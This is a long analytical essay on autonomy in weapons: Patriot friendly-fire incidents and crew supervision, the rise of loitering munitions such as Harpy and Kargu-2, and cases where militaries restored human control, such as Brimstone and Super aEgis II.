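Central Command's account differs on the second step. Its investigators found that the crews of two batteries and the staff of a command centre mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In the summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the staff believed they had to launch quickly and broke procedure when they ordered the battery to launch status. So either the director meant to fire, or he only ordered the battery to prepare and the machine's settings caused it to fire.

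The stopgap failed on both accounts. The second look added little because the people taking it were looking at the same false track. If Hawley is right, the stopgap also created a new hazard, because returning a launcher to ready now effectively authorised a shot. In semi-automatic mode, the launcher would still have waited for an operator's approval after the same order. Hawley believes the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight, which Hawley considers unfair hindsight.

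### Taking away the right to fire

Patriot units in the field worked under the Air Force's operational control. After White's death, the Air Force withdrew their engagement authority, even for self-defence, so a battery could fire only when the Air Force specifically authorised the shot. This rollback moved the firing decision up the chain of command but did not change the machine. Hawley writes that it "took Patriot out of the fight". The batteries fired no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily no more ballistic missiles arrived for them to intercept.

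The Air Force gave up very little by restricting Patriot's fire against aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq, only a right to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The coalition had flown some 41,000 sorties, so an unidentified aircraft was very probably friendly. There was also usually time to ask about an aircraft before firing, since a jet flying at 250 metres a second needs ten minutes to cover 150 kilometres.

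A ballistic missile covers the same distance much faster. Without air resistance and on the most efficient path, its flight time is roughly √(2R/g), where R is the range in metres and g is 9.81 metres per second squared, or about 175 seconds for 150 kilometres. In that time the radar has to detect the missile, the battery has to report it, a distant headquarters has to decide and reply, and the interceptor has to reach it. Hawley says the time is often too short for this to be practical. A force under real missile attack would probably have to return authority to the batteries or approve a whole class of shots in advance, which is close to what an automatic mode provides.

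The restriction was therefore never tested in conditions where it would have been a disadvantage. It did last, at least on paper. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar limits were still in force and that the Air Force retained authority over any Patriot shot. Those 14 years of tighter control, during which Patriot kept its automatic mode, count against the claim that a military never takes back authority it has delegated to a machine.

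### What a poorly trained crew adds

Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". On paper, a crew in automatic mode is on the loop and can stop an attack. To do that well, the operators need a reason to doubt the computer, such as knowing that friendly aircraft use a certain corridor, that a track is too slow for a missile, or that the software tends to make this particular mistake. A crew that knows none of these things will let every shot go ahead, as would happen if there were no crew.

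The same is true in semi-automatic mode if operators approve whatever the computer recommends. The crew that shot down the Tornado did check for an IFF reply, but their training had left them with little else they could use to question the symbol on the screen. Patriot already operated under a requirement for "positive human control", and Hawley complains that officials considered this requirement met as long as somebody was sitting at the console.

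Training can teach operators how the software fails, but it does less to keep them alert during long quiet periods. In 2004 General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching for rare events. When the computer has been running things for hours, they also lose track of the wider situation, so they are slow to notice problems and take over.

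Hawley has come to doubt that anyone can supervise the system reliably. He writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means and that expecting dependable supervision is in many respects unreasonable. This goes further than most of his recommendations, which concern better training and longer experience. But he doesn't oppose automatic fire altogether. He thinks that against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, operators who interfere too much could be as dangerous as those who trust the system too much.

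### Trying to put people back

After 2003, the Army tried to restore human judgement by adding another layer of oversight to engagement decisions and teaching operators to question the computer's classifications. It also improved the classification software and gave battalions satellite radios to reach the headquarters that held engagement authority, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004).

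A more ambitious plan was to move the decision to fire from "two people inside a van" to a larger command post, similar to the control room of an Aegis cruiser. Soldiers trained on the new arrangement in 2005 and 2006, then tested it along with new software. Hawley's team observed the training and found that soldiers completed the lessons without reaching the required standard. Friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still frequent during the test. The Army's own evaluators concluded that the existing training standard did not prepare operators well enough for the new software. Eleven years later, Hawley reported that such incidents still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

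This episode is better evidence of lock-in than the survival of the automatic mode, which missile defence probably justifies anyway. Senior officers wanted more human control over Patriot and paid for new equipment to get it. They could not restore that control quickly, because the Army moved operators on to other jobs before they became expert and lengthened their training only slightly. Hawley also faults the acquisition process, which he calls an "irreversible waterfall", for leaving most testing until the design is nearly complete.

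### How far Hawley's account can be trusted

Much of this history depends on Hawley, who helped with the early studies, gave the 1992 warning, led the human-factors review after the accidents and then wrote about all three. He did not publish the 1992 paper until 2005, in a later version, so readers cannot easily check what he predicted before the accidents. Hawley is also the only source given for a remark by a warrant officer from the Army's inquiry, who told him the paper had "predicted everything". Some of his strongest quotations are from classified reports, including the board's finding that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. He also specializes in human performance, where he finds the main fault. He concedes that his field can predict the kinds of error much better than their number or timing.

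The Defense Science Board's task force provides a useful check on Hawley's team because it finished in June 2004, before the team had done most of its work. Its members, who included retired generals and people from defence contractors, weighed the causes differently. They put first the poor performance of the encrypted IFF system, which was already familiar from exercises. The second cause was the lack of shared information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third was Patriot's "largely automatic" way of operating, along with the training that taught operators to trust its software. The task force agreed with Hawley on this third point and recommended that operators have more control.

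The task force was more positive about the missile itself. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight certain successes and one probable one by the task force's count. The task force thought the automatic protocol would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for nine missiles spread over 30 days among 41,000 friendly sorties.

Those numbers help to explain how a fairly accurate weapon could produce such a bad ratio. Two of the American batteries' 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft, but that was only one aircraft for every 20,500 of the 41,000 sorties. With nine real missiles to shoot at, Patriot would have had to attack no more than about one sortie in 450,000 to keep friendly fire to 1 per cent of its engagements. Few sensors are that reliable, so in such a war the improvement has to come from outside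 information about whose aircraft are where. This supports the board's emphasis on IFF and communications as much as Hawley's on training.

Two other investigations fit a broader explanation. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had travelled with a Patriot battery during the war, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. McCarthy's *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013) re-examined the Tornado case using a method for finding weaknesses at every level of command. It found several inadequate controls besides the aircraft's broken equipment.

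### Ukraine, the Gulf and Patriot today

Ukrainian crews have since moved some decisions back to people without waiting for an accident. Commanders told the New York Times that crews switched Patriot to manual mode to avoid wasting interceptors on cheap drones, according to a summary of the interviews in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine rewrote the Patriot playbook* (2026). Hawley describes Patriot as having no fully manual setting, so "manual" probably means that an operator authorises each launch. In Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Soldiers Down Ballistic Targets with Single Patriot Missile* (2026), a unit commander says that his crews use one interceptor on certain complex targets where the firing doctrine calls for two to four.

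Ukrainian crews' practice against ballistic missiles is harder to reconcile with Hawley's view. Kyiv Post, drawing on a March 2026 report in The Times, writes that operators often turn off automatic targeting against newer Russian missiles, which fly complex paths to hide their targets, and wait until the last possible moment to fire. If so, an experienced crew can sometimes do better than the preset logic even against the missiles that were supposed to require it. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officers, who have reason to make their crews look good, and it doesn't show how often the method fails. But it is consistent with Hawley's argument about expertise, since these crews have had years of constant practice that peacetime American units could not get.

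The same reporting describes very different practice in the Gulf, where Patriot crews faced Iranian missiles and drones after war broke out on 28 February 2026. Kyiv Post cites analysts as saying that Gulf crews often left their systems in automatic mode while they took cover. UNITED24 Media, another Ukrainian outlet citing The Times, says "sometimes". Either version would mean that nobody was on the loop while the crew was away from the console. The claim is secondhand, and Ukraine was offering the Gulf states its own expertise at the time.

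The worst friendly-fire incident of that war does not seem to have involved Patriot. On 2 March, local time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six aircrew ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which led some commentators to suspect a missile battery. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) still considered Patriot the more likely cause. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter who said that at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reports a claim on Iranian state television in June that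 an intrusion by Iranian aircraft had caused the confusion. If a fighter did fire the missiles, a pilot probably chose to launch them, which makes the incident more like the Gettysburg's attack on friendly jets than the F-18 case of 2003.

It is less clear whether the Air Force still approves every American Patriot shot. Hawley said in 2017 that it did, but the United States and its allies reportedly launched more than 800 Patriot missiles in the first four days of the Iran war. If many targets arrived together, headquarters could hardly have considered each shot separately, so commanders may well have delegated authority or given it in advance. A shortage of interceptors could now push American forces towards the Ukrainian approach. The war had used up about 1,500 interceptors by late August, according to AP's *Iran war has burned through 65% of US Patriot missiles, analysis says* (2026),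 which gives American crews a reason besides friendly fire to question each launch.

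## How did autonomy move from defence to attack in loitering munitions?

Patriot and Phalanx defend a place against incoming targets, whereas a loitering munition goes looking for targets, so its crew knows much less in advance. Sailors who enable a Phalanx know that any shooting will happen close to their ship, that the target will probably be fast and heading towards them, and that the engagement will last seconds. The crew of an autonomous loitering munition may know only what kind of object it will attack. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints a 2021 statement in which the ICRC told governments that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, or the precise time or place of the attack.

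### A larger area and a longer wait

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 of these weapons, which at least 16 states had acquired. Those made for use against people or armour could fly for 15 minutes to six hours and had ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A 50-kilometre range covers at most about 7,850 square kilometres, compared with about 7 for the effective range of Phalanx. Crews can confine a munition to a much smaller search area.

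The length of the wait matters at least as much as the size of the area. A crew may be right that no civilians are nearby when it launches, but the small Turkish Kargu-2 can fly for half an hour, in which time a bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can arrive from 25 kilometres away. The Dutch peace organisation PAX notes more generally in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that users of mobile autonomous weapons may not always know where and when an attack will happen.

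Recognising a target is also harder in attack than in defence. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, Phalanx's computer checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its path leads to the ship and how fast it is moving. An incoming missile meets these tests because it is attacking, but a parked lorry does nothing to show which side it belongs to. The first weapons that searched for targets on their own therefore needed targets whose behaviour identified them.

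### Why radars came first

A radar reveals its position whenever it transmits. In the 1982 Lebanon war, Israel was very successful against enemy air defences, using decoy drones to tempt crews to switch on their radars and missiles to home in on the signals. Boulanin and Verbruggen trace the Harpy drone to that experience. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed it in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The drone carried its own radar-seeking sensor and could wait for a radar to start transmitting.

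Attacks on radars were easy to delegate to a machine. Each type of radar transmits in particular frequency bands, so the Harpy can recognise one from its library of signals. Civilians rarely own anything similar. Zachary Kallenborn, an American drone analyst whom Rešlová quotes, said that a child in the street "isn't going to have a high-powered radar in their backpack". A person could add little to the decision, because the Harpy has no camera and an operator would have seen only the signal that the machine had already matched. Even a failed attack can be useful, since a crew that switches off its radar to escape the drone also stops guiding missiles.

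The signal does not reveal everything that the law of war requires an attacker to consider. A match looks the same whether the radar is in an empty field or next to a block of flats, so the people who draw the search area have to rule out the second case beforehand. They can do this more reliably for a desert air base than for a city.

IAI sold versions of the Harpy to China, India, South Korea and Turkey. Bode and Watts, citing the ICRC, write that it remains unclear whether armed forces have fielded weapons like the Harpy in an autonomous mode.

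### Harop puts an operator back

IAI began work on the Harop in the late 1990s and showed it at an Indian air show in 2009. It carries a camera and a two-way radio link. The operator chooses where the drone will wait and can send it elsewhere during the flight. The operator looks at the target on video before authorising the attack and can call off the dive. IAI also developed a radio link for the Harpy in the early 2000s so that an operator could assign it targets remotely.

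The Harop also attacks more kinds of target, so adding an operator was not simply a retreat from autonomy. A radar-seeking sensor cannot find a tank, or a missile launcher whose radar is off. A camera can, but recognising them in cluttered surroundings was then much harder for a computer than matching radio signals. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the Harop and its 2016 relative, the Harpy NG, can still attack autonomously, though forces seem to reserve that mode for radars. The machine therefore kept its old role, and the operator handled the additional targets. Bode and Watts are more cautious, writing only that the Harop may be capable of attacking without human assessment.

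Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, hitting six military targets. One was a bus carrying volunteers, seven of whom died, according to a spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that operators controlled the attacks, but their source is an Azerbaijani defence website. Bode and Watts think the quality of human control is uncertain and consider whether the seven could have been the first people killed by a "killer robot", a phrase they take from *Time*. An autonomous attack seems unlikely because a bus does not transmit radar signals, so a person must have picked it if the Harop's autonomous mode works only against radars.

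In the 2020 war over the same territory, Azerbaijan had roughly 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers, all Israeli designs. Its forces reportedly converted old An-2 biplanes into remotely piloted decoys. When Armenian air defences tracked the biplanes, Harops dived on the radars, much as Israel had followed its decoys with missiles in 1982. Azerbaijan later used loitering munitions against artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. Analysts counted the wrecked vehicles from photographs and video, but the images do not show which munition did the damage or who chose the target.

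### Smaller drones and human targets

The American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan led to a second generation of loitering munitions, some small enough to fit in a backpack. The operator of a typical one, the American Switchblade, marks a target on a video feed, and the drone then follows that target even if it moves. Russia's Lancet and Turkey's Kargu-2 are also small, and they are the only weapons in Bode and Watts's catalogue for which the researchers found references to artificial intelligence.

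The Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that Russia has modified and launched in large numbers at Ukraine, is often listed with loitering munitions like the Harpy, although it works differently. The basic version can fly much further than a Harpy, but its crew sets the exact strike location by entering coordinates before launch, so it is closer to a slow, cheap cruise missile.

The table compares five of these weapons. The flight times come from Boulanin and Verbruggen and from Bode and Watts.

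| Weapon | Main targets | Flight or waiting time | How it gets a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Radars | 2 hours | The drone attacks a radar whose signal matches its list |
| Harop | Radars, launchers, vehicles | 6 hours | An operator picks from video; the drone can probably pick radars itself |
| Orbiter 1K | People, unarmoured vehicles | 2.5 to 3 hours | An operator watches video; autonomous mode reported |
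| Switchblade | People, light vehicles | 10 minutes (smaller version) | An operator marks the target and the drone follows it |
| Kargu-2 | Vehicles, people | 30 minutes | Disputed |

Most loitering munitions are more like the Switchblade than the Harpy. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that the large majority were remotely controlled. They listed nine that could attack autonomously or were meant to. Five of these, including LOCAAS, were American, British or German programmes, and all five were cancelled. The other four, the Harpy, Harop, Harpy NG and Orbiter 1K, were all Israeli and in service. The Harpy had six users and the Harop five. These counts cover only weapons that can wait for at least about half an hour, so they exclude the Switchblade and are a poor guide to the smallest drones.

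Six years later Bode and Watts found a wider range of targets and settings. Of their 24 munitions, 14 had target profiles for people, and makers advertised 18 for use in towns and cities. All 24 could navigate at least partly on their own, and at least eight had some form of target recognition, according to advertisements or press descriptions. But makers presented most of them as having a person in the loop, and a majority had an abort function. So autonomy over the attack had not grown steadily since the Harpy, but the targets had expanded from radars to vehicles and then to people.

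### What "fully autonomous" means in a brochure

Much of the evidence for autonomy in these weapons comes from companies trying to sell them. Elbit Systems calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous", but says in the same sentence that it strikes targets designated by an operator. Poland's WB Group advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode" for its Warmate, but that mode also works on selected targets. In both cases the phrase seems to describe a drone that steers itself into a target a person has already chosen. DefendTex, an Australian maker, has instead promised that its drones will never attack without human authorisation.

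Bode and Watts infer from such material that many loitering munitions have a "latent" ability to identify and attack targets by themselves, though they say they could not verify this from public sources. The inference is stronger for weapons with target recognition software than for those that only track a marked target, because following a vehicle on video is much easier than deciding which vehicle to attack.

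Bode and Watts also argue that loitering munitions can have wide-area effects, since an attack might fall anywhere within a radius of up to 50 kilometres. This is true of a Harpy. With a Switchblade, the operator chooses where to strike within that radius, as with a howitzer, so a larger radius does not by itself make an individual attack less predictable. Their worry about operators is more convincing. A soldier who carries the launcher in a backpack decides near the front line and under stress, often from a small video image, and may simply accept what the software has highlighted. Hawley saw similar behaviour in Patriot crews, who worked inside a van with much better communications. But Bode and Watts did not observe or test loitering munition crews, so how often this happens is unknown.

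### What happened in Libya

The best-known claim of an autonomous attack on people rests on two sentences in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). The panel was investigating breaches of the arms embargo and described the fighting to show how much Turkish equipment had changed the war. In spring 2020, forces loyal to the UN-recognised government drove Khalifa Haftar's troops back from Tripoli. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

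The passage leaves several things open:

- **Which weapon attacked.** Because of the word "or", any particular attack could have come from a remotely piloted drone. Government forces were also firing howitzers and rockets.
- **Whether the Kargu-2 acted alone.** The second sentence concerns how somebody had programmed the weapons, and does not describe a particular attack. A drone that flies to preset coordinates needs no radio link either, although the word "find" suggests a search.
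- **Whether it killed anyone.** The panel mentions "significant casualties" in the next paragraph, but there it is writing about Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems.
- **Who supplied the information.** For this part of its account the panel lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two think-tank publications, its own analysis and social media commentary. The list does not link any of them to the statement about programming.

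The idea that the attack was the first of its kind came from press coverage, not from the panel's passage. The panel's report is dated 8 March 2021, and on 20 May Kallenborn published an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* whose title asked whether a flying killer robot had been used in Libya and answered "quite possibly". Newspapers and websites followed within days. *The Independent* ran the headline *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed*, and Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* mentioned deaths that the panel had not attributed to the drone. KPBS (2021), an American public broadcaster, reported as fact that the Kargu-2 could operate both autonomously and manually, as its maker had advertised. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) noted that the panel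 had not specified whether anyone was killed. In 2023 Bode and Watts described Libya as "widely reported" to be the site of the first combat use of an autonomous weapon, a description they doubted.

Kallenborn thought the panel had "heavily" implied that the drones used machine learning to pick targets. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, replied that the Kargu-2 could be used this way but that nobody necessarily knew whether it had been. McDonald's reading is safer because the panel's published account does not establish that a machine selected anyone as a target. The panel had access to confidential sources, however, and may well have known more than it published.

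STM, the Turkish state-owned company that makes the Kargu-2, had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" in 2018. After the coverage it dropped the word "autonomous" from its description of the drone and stressed that an operator controls every strike. Its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. Bode and Watts think STM changed only the wording, which would mean it did not roll back the drone's autonomy. The new wording does show that STM expected customers or governments to disapprove of autonomous attacks on people, so the Harpy's long service had not made such attacks acceptable.

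A real rollback would be hard to confirm from outside. Kallenborn observed that a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". An inspector examining a wreck might find the camera and processor needed for autonomous attack, but these would be there even if the operator had made every decision.

### Did these weapons grow out of defensive ones?

In one version of the slippery-slope argument, armed forces accept Phalanx firing automatically at missiles, become used to it, and then allow machines such as the Harpy and later the Kargu-2 to attack other things. The Harpy followed Phalanx by about a decade, which is consistent with this argument, but the argument holds only if the earlier weapon also helped bring about the later one.

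The technical history suggests that loitering munitions developed from homing weapons rather than from automatic air defences. The Wren torpedo was homing in on ships decades before Phalanx. Homing missiles developed the same idea, and *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* notes that thousands of air-to-air missiles now guide themselves to their targets. The Harpy combines an anti-radar missile with a drone, and Boulanin and Verbruggen do not include defensive guns in their account of its origins. Its main innovation was to let a homing weapon wait for a target. The CAPTOR mine, which releases a torpedo, had already done something similar at sea, also without drawing on automatic air defence.

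The two lines are not completely separate. Work's 2021 history for CNAS, an American think tank, describes how smaller and cheaper computers spread through the US forces and over time added autonomy to both munitions and the systems that launch them. Air defence also helped create the demand for the Harpy, which Israel built to target the radars of the better air defences its opponents were acquiring. In that sense, automation on one side encouraged automation on the other through rivalry, not because the same people became comfortable with handing over decisions.

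Defensive weapons could still have mattered as a precedent. A minister who has approved a gun that fires by itself may find it easier to approve a drone that does so, even if different engineers designed the two. In a post for the ICRC, Bode and Watts (2023) argue that loitering munitions now set problematic precedents for human control. The best evidence of such influence would be officials defending a new weapon by pointing to an accepted one. The Harpy's early buyers would not have needed to cite Phalanx, because anti-radar missiles were a closer comparison.

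The precedent had limited influence for a long time. In the 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, the ICRC proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest mostly to objects that are military by nature. It considered these proposals consistent with current military practice. The ICRC had a reason to make its proposals sound modest, because it was trying to persuade governments, but its claim still suggests that thirty years of the Harpy had not made autonomous attacks on people normal.

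### Has autonomy been locked in?

People with power wanted more human control over loitering munitions, and they often got it. IAI developed a radio link for the Harpy and designed the Harop around an operator. The governments behind the five cancelled programmes gave up autonomous loitering weapons before fielding them. Adding an operator was fairly easy because it takes only a camera and a radio link, and most later munitions have both. Training, contracts and crew sizes had also not yet been built around autonomous attack, whereas the US Army had organised Patriot around its automatic mode.

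Nobody with that kind of authority seems to have tried to remove autonomous attack against radars from the Harpy family, and IAI kept the mode in the Harpy NG in 2016. Even if someone had tried, the mode would probably have survived on its merits, because a radar may transmit only briefly, the drone may be too far away for a reliable radio link, and the operator can see little that the sensor cannot. A force that had never owned a Harpy could reasonably choose one today, so the Harpy does not meet the test for lock-in.

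When Bode and Watts finished their study, most forces had not adopted autonomous attacks on vehicles or people, so there was little to reverse. This has begun to change with Russia's V2U and with drones in Ukraine that steer themselves over the last stretch after jamming cuts the radio link. A software update may be enough to let such a drone choose its own target. Removing that ability later could be just as easy, provided the force still trusts its radio link and has enough operators.

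## Which expansions of autonomy were reversed, and how?

Besides the Patriot restrictions of 2003, there are a few documented cases of a force giving up a machine's ability to choose targets, or buying the machine and keeping that ability switched off. The measures ranged from scrapping missiles to protecting a gun's autonomous mode with a password. The reasons were often practical, and concern about letting machines choose targets was only sometimes the main one.

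### The Tomahawk that searched for ships

In the early 1970s Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the head of the US Navy, wanted an anti-ship missile with a much longer range than the Harpoon, then in development. This led to the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), which entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983. It could fly about 460 kilometres, far beyond the reach of a ship's own radar. According to Work, the crew fired it along a bearing with an estimated distance to the target. Near the expected position, the missile began to weave, searching for enemy radar signals and using its own radar to lock on to a ship.

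The missile had to search for its target because the ship kept moving during the flight. At 880 kilometres an hour, the missile takes about 31 minutes to reach its maximum range. A ship doing 30 knots can travel 29 kilometres in any direction in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,650 square kilometres. If the sighting was already half an hour old at launch, the circle grows to about 10,000 square kilometres, and the missile could hit any merchant ship inside it.

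The Navy retired TASM in the early 1990s without ever firing it in combat. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes its short life to the fleet's inability at the time to identify and target ships several hundred miles away. The missile could search for a ship that had moved since its position was reported, but it could not tell the crew what else was in the search area. The Navy also had a better use for the same airframe in the land-attack Tomahawk, which flew to fixed targets that planners had mapped beforehand and was the version presidents wanted after the 1991 Gulf War. None of these accounts mentions an objection in principle to a missile choosing which ship to attack.

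The Navy soon tried to restore the capability. In 1994 it began work on a Tomahawk that could attack both ships and land targets, and one option was a seeker that would find targets by itself. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, an entry in an online missile directory, records that the Navy cancelled this version in May 1996 because it cost too much. For the next two decades the fleet relied on the Harpoon, which had a range of about 124 kilometres.

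According to *Army of None*, a person chooses the target for its successor, the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM). A sailor selects a ship tracked by satellite, and the missile uses its sensors to distinguish that ship from others nearby. This description is based on a simulation video by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, which had removed the word "autonomous" from its description of the missile after critical press coverage in 2014. Boulanin and Verbruggen list LRASM among the few guided munitions with some autonomy in target selection, though they say details are scarce.

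The Tomahawk is also returning to the anti-ship role. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 4* describes the new Maritime Strike version as restoring the long-range capability that the fleet lost when TASM was retired. The missile has a seeker for moving ships, though little is public about it, and a satellite link that lets a crew redirect it in flight. If crews use that link to confirm the target, the Navy will have regained TASM's range without bringing back its autonomy.

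The United States also retired its torpedo-releasing mines, including CAPTOR. Scharre and Horowitz report the retirement but give no reason for it. They note that Russia and China still had such a mine, the PMK-2, in 2015.

### A munition that nobody bought, with or without an operator

LOCAAS never entered service, so its cancellation was restraint rather than a rollback, but its history is a way to test Work's claim that the Pentagon has shown restraint.

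The LOCAAS programme began in the mid-1990s. *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS* (Parsch, 2006) describes a 45-kilogram munition with a small jet engine that searched from a height of about 230 metres, scanning the ground with a laser and comparing what it found with stored target signatures. Warwick reports that an early unpowered version picked a Scud launcher out of an array of tanks in a test. In March 2003 a complete LOCAAS searched for a target and destroyed it without help.

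LOCAAS carried fuel for about 30 minutes at 370 kilometres an hour. By Work's figures, it could fly out 70 miles (113 kilometres) and then search 62 square miles (160 square kilometres). The flight out would have taken 18 minutes, leaving about 12 for the search. Even with so short a search, by Work's account, Pentagon leaders worried about what would happen if the area or duration grew.

Lockheed Martin did add the radio link whose cost and vulnerability Work mentions. Parsch reports that it was a two-way satellite connection, installed because commanders would often want the option to intervene. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a test in which LOCAAS flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes, then identified and reported targets with an operator in the loop. In September 2006 the Pentagon had still not decided whether to buy LOCAAS, and the programme was eventually cancelled,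 according to Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*.

So the Pentagon also passed up the version that required a person's approval first. Fear of the machine's judgement cannot fully explain that. Cost and timing probably also mattered, since by 2006 American forces were mostly fighting insurgents, who had no missile launchers to hide. LOCAAS is therefore weaker evidence of principled restraint than Work suggests.

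Resistance within the armed forces can have the same effect. The Pentagon cancelled J-UCAS, its joint programme for a stealthy combat drone, in 2006, at the height of a defence spending boom. The Navy later turned its own follow-on project into a tanker, although Congress was pressing for a combat aircraft. *Army of None* attributes this to a culture that welcomed drones for surveillance and supply but reserved combat for people. That culture has weakened since the book was written, and the Air Force is now developing armed drones to fly alongside its fighters.

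### Brimstone gets a laser

The British Brimstone missile is a clearer case because the Royal Air Force already had the weapon in service when it decided it could not let the missile attack by itself.

The RAF asked for an autonomous, all-weather anti-tank missile in 1982 to use against Soviet armour. The Ministry of Defence cancelled the project in 1990, restarted it two years later and brought Brimstone into service in March 2005. According to CSIS, an American think tank, the missile had two modes when carried by a Tornado jet. In direct mode, the crew designated the target before release. In indirect mode, for targets beyond their line of sight, they programmed a "kill box" on the ground, and the missile searched it for vehicles. Its radar worked at 94 gigahertz, a frequency high enough to give an image that software could compare with known vehicle types. The missile was designed so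 that nobody had to keep a laser on the target.

By then the RAF was fighting insurgents in Iraq and preparing to send Tornados to Afghanistan. According to Defense Media Network, the rules of engagement required a person to watch the target until impact, and a school bus looks much like a pickup truck full of fighters on Brimstone's radar. Boulanin and Verbruggen, by contrast, report that the missile attacked only armoured vehicles and could reject buses and cars. If they are right, Brimstone posed little danger to school buses but was useless against insurgents, who drove pickups. Programming the missile to attack pickups would not have helped, because radar images don't show who is inside.

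In 2007 the RAF issued an urgent requirement for a second seeker. Its chief, Sir Glenn Torpy, confirmed the funding in June 2008, and FlightGlobal reported that the new seeker would put a person in the loop to reduce targeting errors and harm to civilians. Engineers fitted a small laser sensor beside the radar in the missile's nose, so the missile could fly to a spot marked by an aircrew or a soldier on the ground.

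The RAF first converted 300 missiles, and a December 2010 contract covered new seekers for 150 more. FlightGlobal dates the first combat use to Afghanistan in 2008, but the CSIS date of June 2009 fits better because the Tornados were not due to reach Afghanistan until early 2009.

The radar mode stayed in the missile. On 15 September 2011, during the NATO campaign in Libya, Tornados fired about two dozen Brimstones in a single salvo at armoured vehicles near Sebha, and the radar guided each missile to a separate target. The RAF said it had never used this technique in action before, and it saw seven or eight vehicles on fire. People had found and chosen the group of vehicles, so the missiles only divided up the targets within it. The mode had been unusable among civilians in Afghanistan three years earlier, but it was acceptable against tanks in the desert without any engineering change.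 MBDA's data sheet *Brimstone* (2023) still lists fire-and-forget attack on several targets at once as one of three modes.

Britain began sending Brimstones to Ukraine in spring 2022, and Ukrainian crews launched them from lorries. The crews had no Tornado overhead to mark targets, but a drone or a forward observer with a laser could do it. Film of a burning tank doesn't show which seeker guided the missile, so the launches don't prove that Ukraine relied on the radar. Radar would have been a natural choice against armoured columns, the target the RAF had in mind in 1982. If Ukrainian crews did use it, the British restriction lapsed when Britain handed over the missiles.

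Brimstone is therefore a rollback at the third depth, a ban on use. The ban was workable because the laser seeker gave crews another way to use the weapon. Without it, the RAF would have had to either leave Brimstone on the ground or loosen its own rules.

### A password for a sentry gun

Super aEgis II is a turret-mounted 12.7 mm machine gun made by the South Korean company DODAAM. It can reportedly detect a person at 3 kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres at night. It recognises people mainly from heat and movement, so it cannot tell a soldier from a civilian.

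Boulanin and Verbruggen report that DODAAM designed the gun to do everything by itself, including challenging intruders through a loudspeaker. Prospective customers worried that it might make mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company then built in three modes, with a person in the loop, on the loop or out of it. In the first, the operator must type a password to unlock the gun before firing it. According to DODAAM, every customer had chosen that mode. The company had an interest in saying so, but StrategyPage (2020) also describes a distant operator as the normal arrangement, with each operator handling several guns.

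The customers lost little by asking for an operator, because they had much more time to respond than a ship does. Someone walking towards the gun at 5 kilometres an hour takes 36 minutes to cover 3 kilometres, and even a runner takes about a quarter of an hour. The gun is useful mainly because it keeps watch without getting tired, and it does that equally well when a person decides whether to shoot.

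Sources disagree about where the guns are deployed. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the 1953 armistice bars such weapons from the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas, so South Korea has never fielded one there. They name Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as reported users. StrategyPage reports that the South Korean army bought most of the guns for use on the zone. Both could be right if the guns are just outside the zone.

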